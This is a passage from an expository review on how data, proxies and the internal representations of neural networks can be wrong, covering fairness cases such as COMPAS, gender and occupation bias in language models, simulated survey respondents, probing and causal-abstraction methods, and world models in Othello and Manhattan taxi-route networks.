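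| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures already known to be sound? | No; a good survey of victims would find equal rates |
| Discriminant | Does it also track something else? | Yes; it tracks the number of patrols |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Probably not; hospitals would not treat twice as many assault victims from Northside |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Northside keeps its extra patrols, which keep its records high |

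They also warn that measures can agree with each other, which is called convergent validity, without measuring what they are meant to measure. COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend, counts someone as reoffending if police arrest them again within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but that agreement would not be evidence that any of them measures crime. The same warning applies to the agreement between models that Huh and colleagues measured.

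The clearest real case comes from American health care, where Obermeyer and colleagues examined a model that selected patients for extra help. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But patients with poor access to care cost little, however ill they are. Only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. The researchers could find this by testing the model's outputs because they had information about patients' health that the model did not use.

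### The dispute over ground truth

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the answers against which developers score a model. For the two districts, those answers are the police records. Friedler and colleagues argue that because nobody can observe the construct directly, guaranteeing fairness requires an assumption about it. They describe two common assumptions.

The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records are close to the truth. If so, treating people with similar records similarly is fair. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in the relevant property, so any difference in the records is an error. If so, decisions that treat the groups alike are free of discrimination. Each policy fails if its assumption is false. If Northside really had twice as many offences, the second policy would erase that difference.

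Birhane argues that "ground truth" always depends on an observer, so there is no single correct description to measure a model against, and a model that scores as precise may only be close to what somebody already presumed. She is partly right, since a legislature decides whether a scuffle between teenagers is an offence, and an officer decides whether to write it down. But once people agree on a definition, the number of offences that meet it does not depend on who is counting. Jacobs and Wallach's approach seems better than either assuming that the records are right or giving up on a standard, because researchers could survey victims to find out which of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions is closer to the truth in these districts.

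### Gender and occupation

Records can be accurate about a group and still lead to wrong descriptions of its members. In one large collection of online biographies, 91 percent of the nurses are women. A model that writes "she" for every nurse is right 91 percent of the time but wrong about every man. A model that gives each nurse a 91 percent chance of being a woman matches the statistics exactly, but it gives the same probability for the men as for the women.

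Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reported in *Science* in 2017 that word vectors trained on ordinary text contain human-like biases. Other researchers had already tried to remove gender bias from such vectors by estimating a "gender direction" from pairs such as "she" and "he" and deleting it from the vectors of other words. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg concluded that these methods hide the bias without removing it. For example, "nurse" may stay close to "receptionist" after the deletion, so words stereotyped as female are still grouped together.

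An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, looked for a gender direction inside four open language models with between 3.8 and 8 billion weights. They took nine pairs of gendered words, averaged the models' internal states for each word over thousands of Wikipedia sentences, and found the main direction along which the pairs differed. They then measured where 470 first names lay along that direction. The names' positions correlated strongly with the share of Americans with each name who are women. A name also moved towards the feminine end after a mention of a mostly female job and towards the masculine end after a mostly male one, especially if the name is common among both men and women.

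The same researchers also tested the models' outputs. They removed the names and pronouns from biographies, inserted each of the 470 names in turn, and asked the models for the person's occupation. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often when they had feminine names and pastors more often when they had masculine ones. One dietitian's biography drew the answer "dietitian" with the name Bonnie and "personal trainer" with the name Hunter.

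The internal measure only partly predicted this bias. Across occupations, its correlation with the bias in the outputs was 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. It failed to predict the bias for nurses and predicted a bias for accountants that didn't appear in the outputs. The researchers changed the names in the input but not the internal states, so the experiment doesn't show that the gender direction causes the errors.

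Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, measured only outputs, at four stages of training. They used the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, whose makers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The model from each stage wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. A second model classified the gender of each main character. It was right 90.5 percent of the time on a separate set of stories whose prompts did state the gender.

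Every stage of post-training made female characters more common. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the pretrained model, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 76 percent. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women made up a larger share of the model's characters than of American workers in 2025. The differences between occupations remained, and carpenters were still almost always men. Gadhia and colleagues treat the workforce figures as a reference point, not a target for models.

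This counts against the simplest version of the inheritance view, in which a model copies its records. In the examples used for the first stage of post-training, mentions of these occupations were mostly male. Words for women were 7.7 percent more common overall than words for men, too small a difference to explain the change. At some point in post-training, the model moved away from both its data and the labour market but kept the old ranking of jobs by gender.

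### Groups whose members all sound alike

Some companies and researchers now use language models in place of people in surveys. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared the answers of four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with those of 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities, such as Black women, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision, and measured only outputs. For each question, it collected 100 written answers from each group and each model.

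The researchers also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to another group. On the question of what life is like in the United States, the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision resembled these imitations more often than they resembled what members of the group wrote. One model, asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the border. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because online text rarely identifies its author's group, and text that names a group is often written by outsiders. Giving the models a name typical of Black people instead of a label such as "Black man" often brought their answers closer to those of Black participants, which fits this explanation.

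The second finding was flattening, meaning that the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five options, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the setting that controls randomness did not solve this, and GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) similarly found that five models gave less varied self-descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters than for other ethnic groups.

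Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to a training loss that rewards likely answers. This explanation is doubtful for pretraining. If 70 percent of people would answer yes and 30 percent no, a model minimizes its average loss by predicting those shares, and answers drawn from its predictions would vary as much as people's. Post-training is a more likely cause, because it rewards the kind of answer that raters prefer.

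Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found a seemingly opposite problem. They asked two Claude and two Llama models to answer questions from an American survey and from a survey of 63 countries, each time as a person with a given background. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. On the international survey, the models predicted individuals' answers 11 to 22 percentage points less accurately than a simple statistical method that used only the same background facts. Larger models did no better on either problem.

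The two findings are compatible. Suppose 6 of 10 people in one group agree with a statement, and 4 of 10 in another. Group membership then explains 4 percent of the variation in their answers. If a model portrays everyone in the first group as agreeing and everyone in the second as disagreeing, it erases the differences within each group and exaggerates the difference between the groups, so membership explains 100 percent of the variation.

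### Differences between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, tested whether simulated surveys preserve the differences between countries. They had four open models answer six questions on social values as residents of Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, and take a personality test as residents of Argentina, Australia and India. They measured how far each country's answers lay from the average of all the countries, then divided the distance for simulated answers by the distance for real people. The simulation understates the differences if this score is below 100 percent and exaggerates them if it is above 100 percent.

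The scores ranged from 184 to 501 percent when the prompt gave only the person's country, but fell to between 14 and 59 percent when it added a detailed personal profile. The profiles may explain some of this flattening, since the researchers drew them from the same list of traits for every country.

The detailed profiles also usually came closest to the real answers when the researchers judged each country separately. A simulation can be fairly close for each country and still lose most of the difference between them. If, for example, 70 percent of people in one country agree with a statement and 50 percent in another, a simulation that gives 61 and 59 percent is off by only 9 points for each country but nearly erases the difference. One that gives 90 and 30 percent is off by 20 points for each and triples the difference. A simulation that gives 50 and 70 percent gets the size of the difference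 exactly right but reverses its direction.

These studies measured outputs, and the same model could flatten or exaggerate depending on how the researchers asked, so the results reveal little about how the models represent countries internally. The studies also concern opinions and personality, and do not show whether a model gets more facts wrong about Kenya than about Germany.

### Facts, values and power

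Pasquinelli and Joler write that the supposedly neutral scientific view is often just "the point of view of power". A critic could object that this turns every disagreement about a model into a disagreement about power. If every description reflects somebody's position, so does the claim that a model distorts society, and there are no independent facts against which to judge the model's accuracy.

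But even if power explains why an error arose and why nobody fixed it, whether it is an error is a separate question. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up the wages a person received within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The people affected had little power over the system, but a payslip is enough to show that the figure was wrong.

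Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about how to measure an agreed property from disputes about which property matters. The argument over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is partly about which property matters. Journalists showed that the program wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its makers replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that police later rearrest 50 of 100 defendants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. A program gives high scores to 50 people in A and 20 in B. Police rearrest 40 of those 50 and 16 of those 20, so a high score is right 80 percent of the time in both groups. But among those not rearrested, 20 percent in A had a high score, compared with 5 percent in B.

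More data cannot settle which kind of equality a court should prefer. But both calculations use arrests to measure reoffending, so if police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, both sets of figures are factually wrong about who reoffended.

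## How to show that an internal state is wrong

To show that one of a trained network's internal states is wrong, researchers have to work out what the state represents, read its value and check that the network's answer depends on it. They need these steps because a network usually outputs only its answer, unlike a benefits system that prints the income it has calculated for someone, which can be checked against a payslip. The tools researchers use can also introduce errors.

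### Three conditions and their tests

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

Millière and Buckner explain the tests with a grammatical example. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". Suppose a language model has a state that records whether the subject is singular or plural. To test whether the model's activations carry this information, researchers train a probe to read the subject's number from them, then check the probe on new sentences. To test whether the model uses the information, they erase it and leave the rest of the activations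 alone. If the model starts writing verbs that don't agree with their subjects, it was relying on that information. Lasri and colleagues found this kind of impairment in 2022.

A state can pass both tests without being the kind of thing that can be wrong. To be wrong, it needs a standard of correctness, which many philosophers derive from the state's function, as with the frog's cells. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this third condition on the grounds that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) calls it redundant for its purposes, since it already requires a model's beliefs to track the truth. But anyone who wants to show that a particular state is wrong has to show that it is capable of being wrong.

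### Repairing the state

Millière and Buckner's test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake in the model's output. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Researchers check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, they change the internal state so that the probe classifies the subject as singular, while changing as little else as possible, and run the model again.

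| The probe reads the subject as | After the correction, the model writes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | "is" | The state was wrong and caused the mistake |
| Plural | "are" | The probe misread the state, or the model took the number from somewhere else |
| Singular | (nothing to correct) | The mistake arose in later layers, or in a state that the probe does not read |

Even a successful repair is not conclusive, because a strong enough push towards "singular" might produce "is" regardless of what caused the mistake. For example, Zahedi and colleagues' fourfold push towards California was a reasonable way to find out whether a model uses a direction, but a push that strong could also override a fault elsewhere. Researchers could test a repair more carefully by moving the state only as far as its usual value for singular subjects, and by checking that equally large changes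 in unrelated directions do not also produce "is".

The test also depends on knowing what the state is supposed to track. If it were supposed to track the number of the nearest noun, "plural" would be the correct value for "The key to the cabinets". The fault would then be in the later layers that use the state to choose a verb, although the repair would work just as well. Researchers can separate these explanations by checking the state on sentences the model gets right. In "The keys to the cabinet", the state should be plural if it tracks the subject and singular if it tracks the nearest noun.

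### A network small enough to check by hand

Causal abstraction applies the same idea to a whole procedure. Researchers propose an algorithm for how a network works, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two shapes and then two faces, and has to judge whether the same relation holds within each pair. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm is to compare the shapes, compare the faces, and then compare the two results.

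Their network has four inputs, x₁ and x₂ for the shapes and x₃ and x₄ for the faces, each either 0 or 1. It first computes

a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|,

which are 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched pair. It then computes

Y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99 × (a + b)).

If Y is 0, the answer is "same relation", and if Y is above 0, the answer is "different relations".

| Inputs | a | b | Y | Answer |
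|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same relation (correct) |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Same relation (correct) |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Different relations (correct) |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, with b forced to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Different relations (wrong) |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, with a and b both forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Same relation (correct) |

The network stores b in two units, one for x₃ − x₄ and one for x₄ − x₃, each of which turns negative numbers into zero. Forcing b to 1 means giving these units the values they would have if the faces differed. In the fourth row, the faces match but the state for them indicates a mismatch, and this one false state changes the answer. In the last row, two false states cancel out, so the answer is correct.

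Networks that learn the task from examples are harder to match to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trained one and could not match the algorithm's variables to particular sets of units. They found a match once they rotated the space of activations, which means reading each variable along a direction that runs across many units. To score a match, researchers copy part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, then count how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

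### A perfect description of a mistake

Suppose a trained network follows this algorithm except for one odd pair of faces, which it treats as matching although they differ. Geiger and colleagues point out that a slightly different algorithm describes this network perfectly. Its second step checks whether the faces match or are the odd pair. Under this description the state is never wrong, even though it seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the odd pair. The same problem arose with the frog, whose cells could be about "flies or pellets".

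Calling the odd pair an error therefore means preferring a simpler description to a more accurate one. One reason to prefer it is that the larger system may treat the network's answer as a mistake. If further training would correct the answer, training is moving the network towards the simple algorithm. A simple algorithm may also give better predictions of what the network will do with new inputs. A child who has learned to compare relations in general should be able to compare arrows pointing up or down as well as faces. If the child fails with arrows, the state that seemed to represent "the same" represents at best sameness among faces.

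We can check both reasons by experiment, so the preference for simplicity need not be just a matter of taste. The preference is also easier to defend when exceptions are rare. If the network went wrong on a third of all faces, the simple algorithm would be a poor description of it, and we would have little reason to call those cases errors in carrying out that algorithm.

### What a probe can add or hide

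A probe is a trained program, so its score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that memorises that "walk" is a verb. It could score well even if the network's states did not record the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The useful measure is then

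selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For example, a complex probe that scores 97 percent on the real task and 92 percent on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 95 and 70 percent has a selectivity of 25 points and provides better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy. Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on the right information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but it does not show that the information is absent.

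*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best probe for that task only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels using the network's states. A probe that has to memorise a lot scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

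Researchers now also design controls for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer. Copying worked more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have done well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

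A probe can also pick up something that usually accompanies the property it is meant to detect. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. A probe that had instead learned which names go together would behave this way, because it would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Anyone who relied on it would mistake the probe's errors for false beliefs in the model.

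The opposite mistake is to use a probe that is too powerful. Baker and colleagues discuss electrical sockets, which people often see as faces. Suppose a system's states for sockets and faces differ, but only in a complicated way that its later stages cannot detect. A powerful probe would separate the states perfectly, and a researcher might conclude that the system has made no error, even though it still treats sockets as faces. To find errors that affect the system, a probe should be able to detect roughly as much as the later stages can.

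### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction has a similar problem with the mapping between network and algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the shapes-and-faces task that compares the shapes and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs at once, but never compares the faces alone. Still, if the shapes match and the answer is "same relation", the faces must match too. A flexible mapping can include this inference and so identify a variable for the faces, although changing that variable means rewriting how the circuit computes its answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

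*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough, that every layer preserves which input the network received, and that each layer has a state that produces each possible output. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's answer, and select a new state that produces that answer. Because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm, we learn nothing about the network from the match.

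Their experiments went further by including networks that could not do the task. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, recording the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models with random weights. The version of Pythia with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most flexible mapping the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. The scores of linear mappings, which allow only rotations and reflections, followed the model's ability much more closely.

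Allowing only linear mappings may not be enough, though Sutter and colleagues recommend it when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features as directions. A linear mapping would miss any features stored in other ways, and it can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can link unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a slightly more flexible mapping, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural, though English verbs don't change with gender. A result like that would look like a successful repair in Millière and Buckner's test.

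Testing the mapping on new examples is a better safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed on names that were not in its training data. If it had identified the model's own variable for the order of names, it should have worked for any names. Running the same analysis on an untrained network also helps, because a method that finds the algorithm there would probably find it in any network.

### Features that are hard to see

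Some analyses miss states that a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to report two properties of its input. The easy property depended on a weighted sum of the inputs, and the hard one depended on how the inputs combined, like a lamp that is on only when exactly one of its two switches is up. The network got both properties right on every new example. But in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than half of the variation in the activations, and the hard one for only about 5 percent.

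Many methods treat the amount of variation as a sign of importance. A plot of this layer's main directions shows clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had not computed it. The same problem affects comparisons between networks. The network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property and very different from one that computed only the hard one. High agreement between models, such as Huh and colleagues measured, might therefore come mostly from simple features.

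Hard properties leave a fainter signal partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first. The gap narrowed when researchers taught the network the hard property first. A hard property can also be computed in several ways, which spreads it over more directions. The experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), used simple artificial data, and the bias may differ in networks trained on more realistic data. Either way, a faint signal is weak evidence that the network has left a property out. It is safer to train a probe for the specific property and then change the state to see whether the output changes.

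### When a world model is more than trivial

A matching structure inside a network may also be trivial. Li and colleagues exclude the most flexible mappings by requiring a simple function to link a world model to the world. They add two conditions to exclude other trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could produce it from the input, and "emergent" if no equally simple function could produce it from the output. The second condition matters because finding a reviewer's mood inside a network is unsurprising if developers trained the network to report moods.

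The shapes-and-faces network meets both conditions. Adding the values of two units gives a, but no weighted sum of the inputs does, because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases a when x₂ is 0 and decreases it when x₂ is 1. Nor can a be worked out from the output, since Y is 0 whether both pairs match or neither does. The network is also causal, because forcing b to a false value can change the answer. It counts as "learned" only in a technical sense, since Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand. The maps that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2 are a less certain case. Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that they are learned, because counts of which words appear together already contain a rough geography.

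Li and colleagues allow the match between a network and the world to be approximate, so a state that matches the facts for 95 towns out of 100 can be part of a world model and still be wrong about the other five. They also suspect that general-purpose systems have only local world models, which work for some inputs but not others. A wrong answer about a town that the world model doesn't cover might come from a missing representation rather than a false one.

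Researchers can find the limits by varying details that should not matter. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that locating a model's internal variables helped predict which versions of a task it would get right. In one task, the model judges whether a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira lies between two numbers. If the variable for the comparison works in dollars but not in lira, researchers know before they see the model's answer where its error begins.

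## Whether wrong answers reveal a wrong internal map

If a network gives directions along a street that does not exist, its internal map may well contain that street, but the map could also be accurate and the network's estimate of its current location wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a network whose domain has a known layout and whose internal states they can read and change. Much of the evidence comes from networks trained on the board game Othello or on taxi routes through Manhattan.

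### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip several discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of the disc on each square.

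Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played, with no board and no rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02 percent.

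The researchers then trained nonlinear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes misread about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. To see whether Othello-GPT used this information, they changed its internal state so that the probe read a different colour on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in training.

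Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Earlier linear probes had been trained to detect black and white instead. They failed on more than 20 percent of squares, which made the network seem to store the board in a complicated way. Black is the current player on one move and the opponent on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6 percent of squares correctly.

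Late in a game, the network probably uses both its internal board and some shortcut to find legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, but changing the board still changed the moves late in the game.

### Local rules and broken rules

Later work suggests that Othello-GPT uses many small rules to build and use its internal board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that responds when a disc has just been played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule ignores the colours of the discs, so on its own it would sometimes be wrong.

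Researchers tried to describe each unit with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one of the layers that work out legal moves, they succeeded for 913 of 2,048 units. They then switched off the units associated with a particular line of discs. On the outer squares, when that line made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent when a different line made the move legal. The drop was more common for the matching line but still rare, so other mechanisms must also contribute. A network can evidently compute an accurate board from fragments, so fragmented processing alone doesn't show that the result is wrong.

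In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1 percent for the next move. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) examined illegal moves in the original network. A move is illegal if the square is occupied, or if the square is empty but the move traps no disc. The second kind includes moves that would have been legal for the opponent. The total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached about 7 percent near the end. This is compatible with the error rate of 0.01 percent, which counts only the top prediction.

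Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify the kind of violation. Even a detector that used no labelled examples and measured only how far the internal state moved between turns scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The network's states therefore carry information about legality, even though it sometimes outputs illegal moves. But Cao and colleagues did not change those states, so it is unclear whether the network could use the information to avoid illegal moves.

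### Taxi routes and an impossible street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start and end points of a real taxi trip and a list of compass directions such as north or south-east. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, and another learned from 91 million random walks between the two points. Nearly 100 percent of the turns the networks predicted were legal. A probe could identify the current intersection from the random-walk network's states 99 percent of the time.

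Legal turns are weak evidence of a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are almost never full. A long series of moves can reveal errors that a single move does not.

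The researchers therefore compared which continuations the networks allowed after two different routes. If both routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network gave every step at least a 1 percent chance after the other route. They call this test "sequence compression" because a network that passes treats many different routes as one situation. In another test, they forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones.

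| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Routes to the same place allow the same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Network recognises continuations that are legal from one place but not another | 20% | 100% |
| Route stays valid when random detours replace 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Route stays valid when the least likely legal turn replaces 75% of turns | 0% | 51% |

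The Othello network trained on random games also did better on these tests than the one trained on championship games. The random-game network passed the same-place test 98 percent of the time, while the championship network almost never did. The comparison is partly unfair, because a network that imitates experts should give a legal but foolish move less than a 1 percent chance. But the championship network also made illegal moves after detours, and Li and colleagues had found its board harder to read, with errors on at least 9.4 percent of squares.

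Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the taxi networks' routes seemed to imply. Their program started with Manhattan's real intersections and added real streets wherever a route was legal. When a route contained an illegal turn, the program added a new street that made as many of the following turns as possible legal. The map for the random-walk network had streets that ran east but were labelled north-west, and others that could exist only as flyovers. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* presented the result as a finding about generative AI in general.

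The method adds a false street for every illegal turn, whatever caused the error. Suppose a network has a perfect map of the road that runs east from Alton through Burley and Corfe to Denby, but its internal state places the taxi at Corfe when it is really at Denby. The network outputs "east", although the road ends at Denby. To make this turn legal, the method has to add a road that leaves Denby heading east and arrives at another town. Every other town is to the west, so the added road is impossible, and it was never on the network's map.

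The researchers also tested whether scattered mistakes could explain the result. They added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's mistakes, and the resulting map looked much closer to the real one. Scattered mistakes are therefore an unlikely explanation. But the test doesn't rule out that the network loses track of its position, which could produce several turns in a row that fit a different part of the city.

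### Inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the random-walk network's internal states. For each intersection, they averaged the states over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections, which gave a direction for that intersection. By comparing states from new rides with these averages, they identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy.

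To test whether the network uses these directions, researchers selected rides where the taxi was one turn from its destination. They changed the network's internal state to indicate another intersection that was also one turn away but needed a different turn. The network chose the right turn for the new intersection in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when the researchers substituted random intersections.

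The network also represents how streets connect intersections. The researchers set its state to one intersection, gave it a move and measured which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. In a separate test, linear probes identified the next intersection 89.2 percent of the time, even for starting points left out of their training.

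The network uses the map through two further mechanisms. It tracks its location using its recent positions. When the researchers removed the record of those positions on rides of about 30 moves, their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. The network also has what they call a goal compass, a pair of directions in its internal state that encode the bearing of the destination. Without the compass, more than 99 percent of turns were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 percent.

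### How an accurate map led to illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues gave the network journeys like those that produced the impossible map. It reached the destination on 81 percent of them and made an illegal turn on 8.5 percent. The shortest possible route was typically 32 moves long, compared with 9 in training. More than half of the illegal turns came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, which hardly ever happens in the training data.

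The network stores its thousands of intersections in superposition, as overlapping directions, and almost all the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's direction is about 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's, so a signal for one also produces a reading about two-thirds as strong for the other. In round numbers close to the measured ones, a signal of 450 for the true intersection gives a reading of 300 for its neighbour. A disturbance that adds 60 to the neighbour's reading still leaves the true intersection ahead. If the true signal drops to 150, the neighbour's reading is 100, and the same disturbance puts the neighbour ahead. Far from the destination, late in a long ride, the true signal weakens and the interference grows.

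Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one, and the record of recent positions can correct the mistake before the next turn. Illegal turns mostly occur when the correct intersection's signal is even weaker and a less similar intersection has the strongest signal. In 24 percent of illegal turns, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals from other intersections were enough to promote an illegal turn. A probe that reported only the strongest intersection would have shown no error in those cases.

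The researchers tested this explanation directly by adding the direction for the taxi's actual intersection to the network's state after every move, to strengthen the true position. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success under forced detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the score on the same-place test rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

The researchers also found that the same-place test doesn't reliably measure whether a network represents two routes as ending at the same place. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network's states identified the same correct intersection at the end of both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the test. The failures came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A poor network can also score fairly well,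 because it can produce the same wrong continuations for both routes. Early in training, one network scored 0.40 although fewer than 2 percent of its rides stayed on real streets.

Holding a map, locating oneself on it and steering by it can therefore fail separately, and each failure looks different from outside.

| What fails | Example | What a passenger would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The map | The network trained on shortest routes, which has a working compass but poor representations of intersections | Good routes until a detour, then illegal turns |
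| Locating the taxi | The random-walk network, late in a long ride | Occasional illegal turns in an otherwise sensible route |
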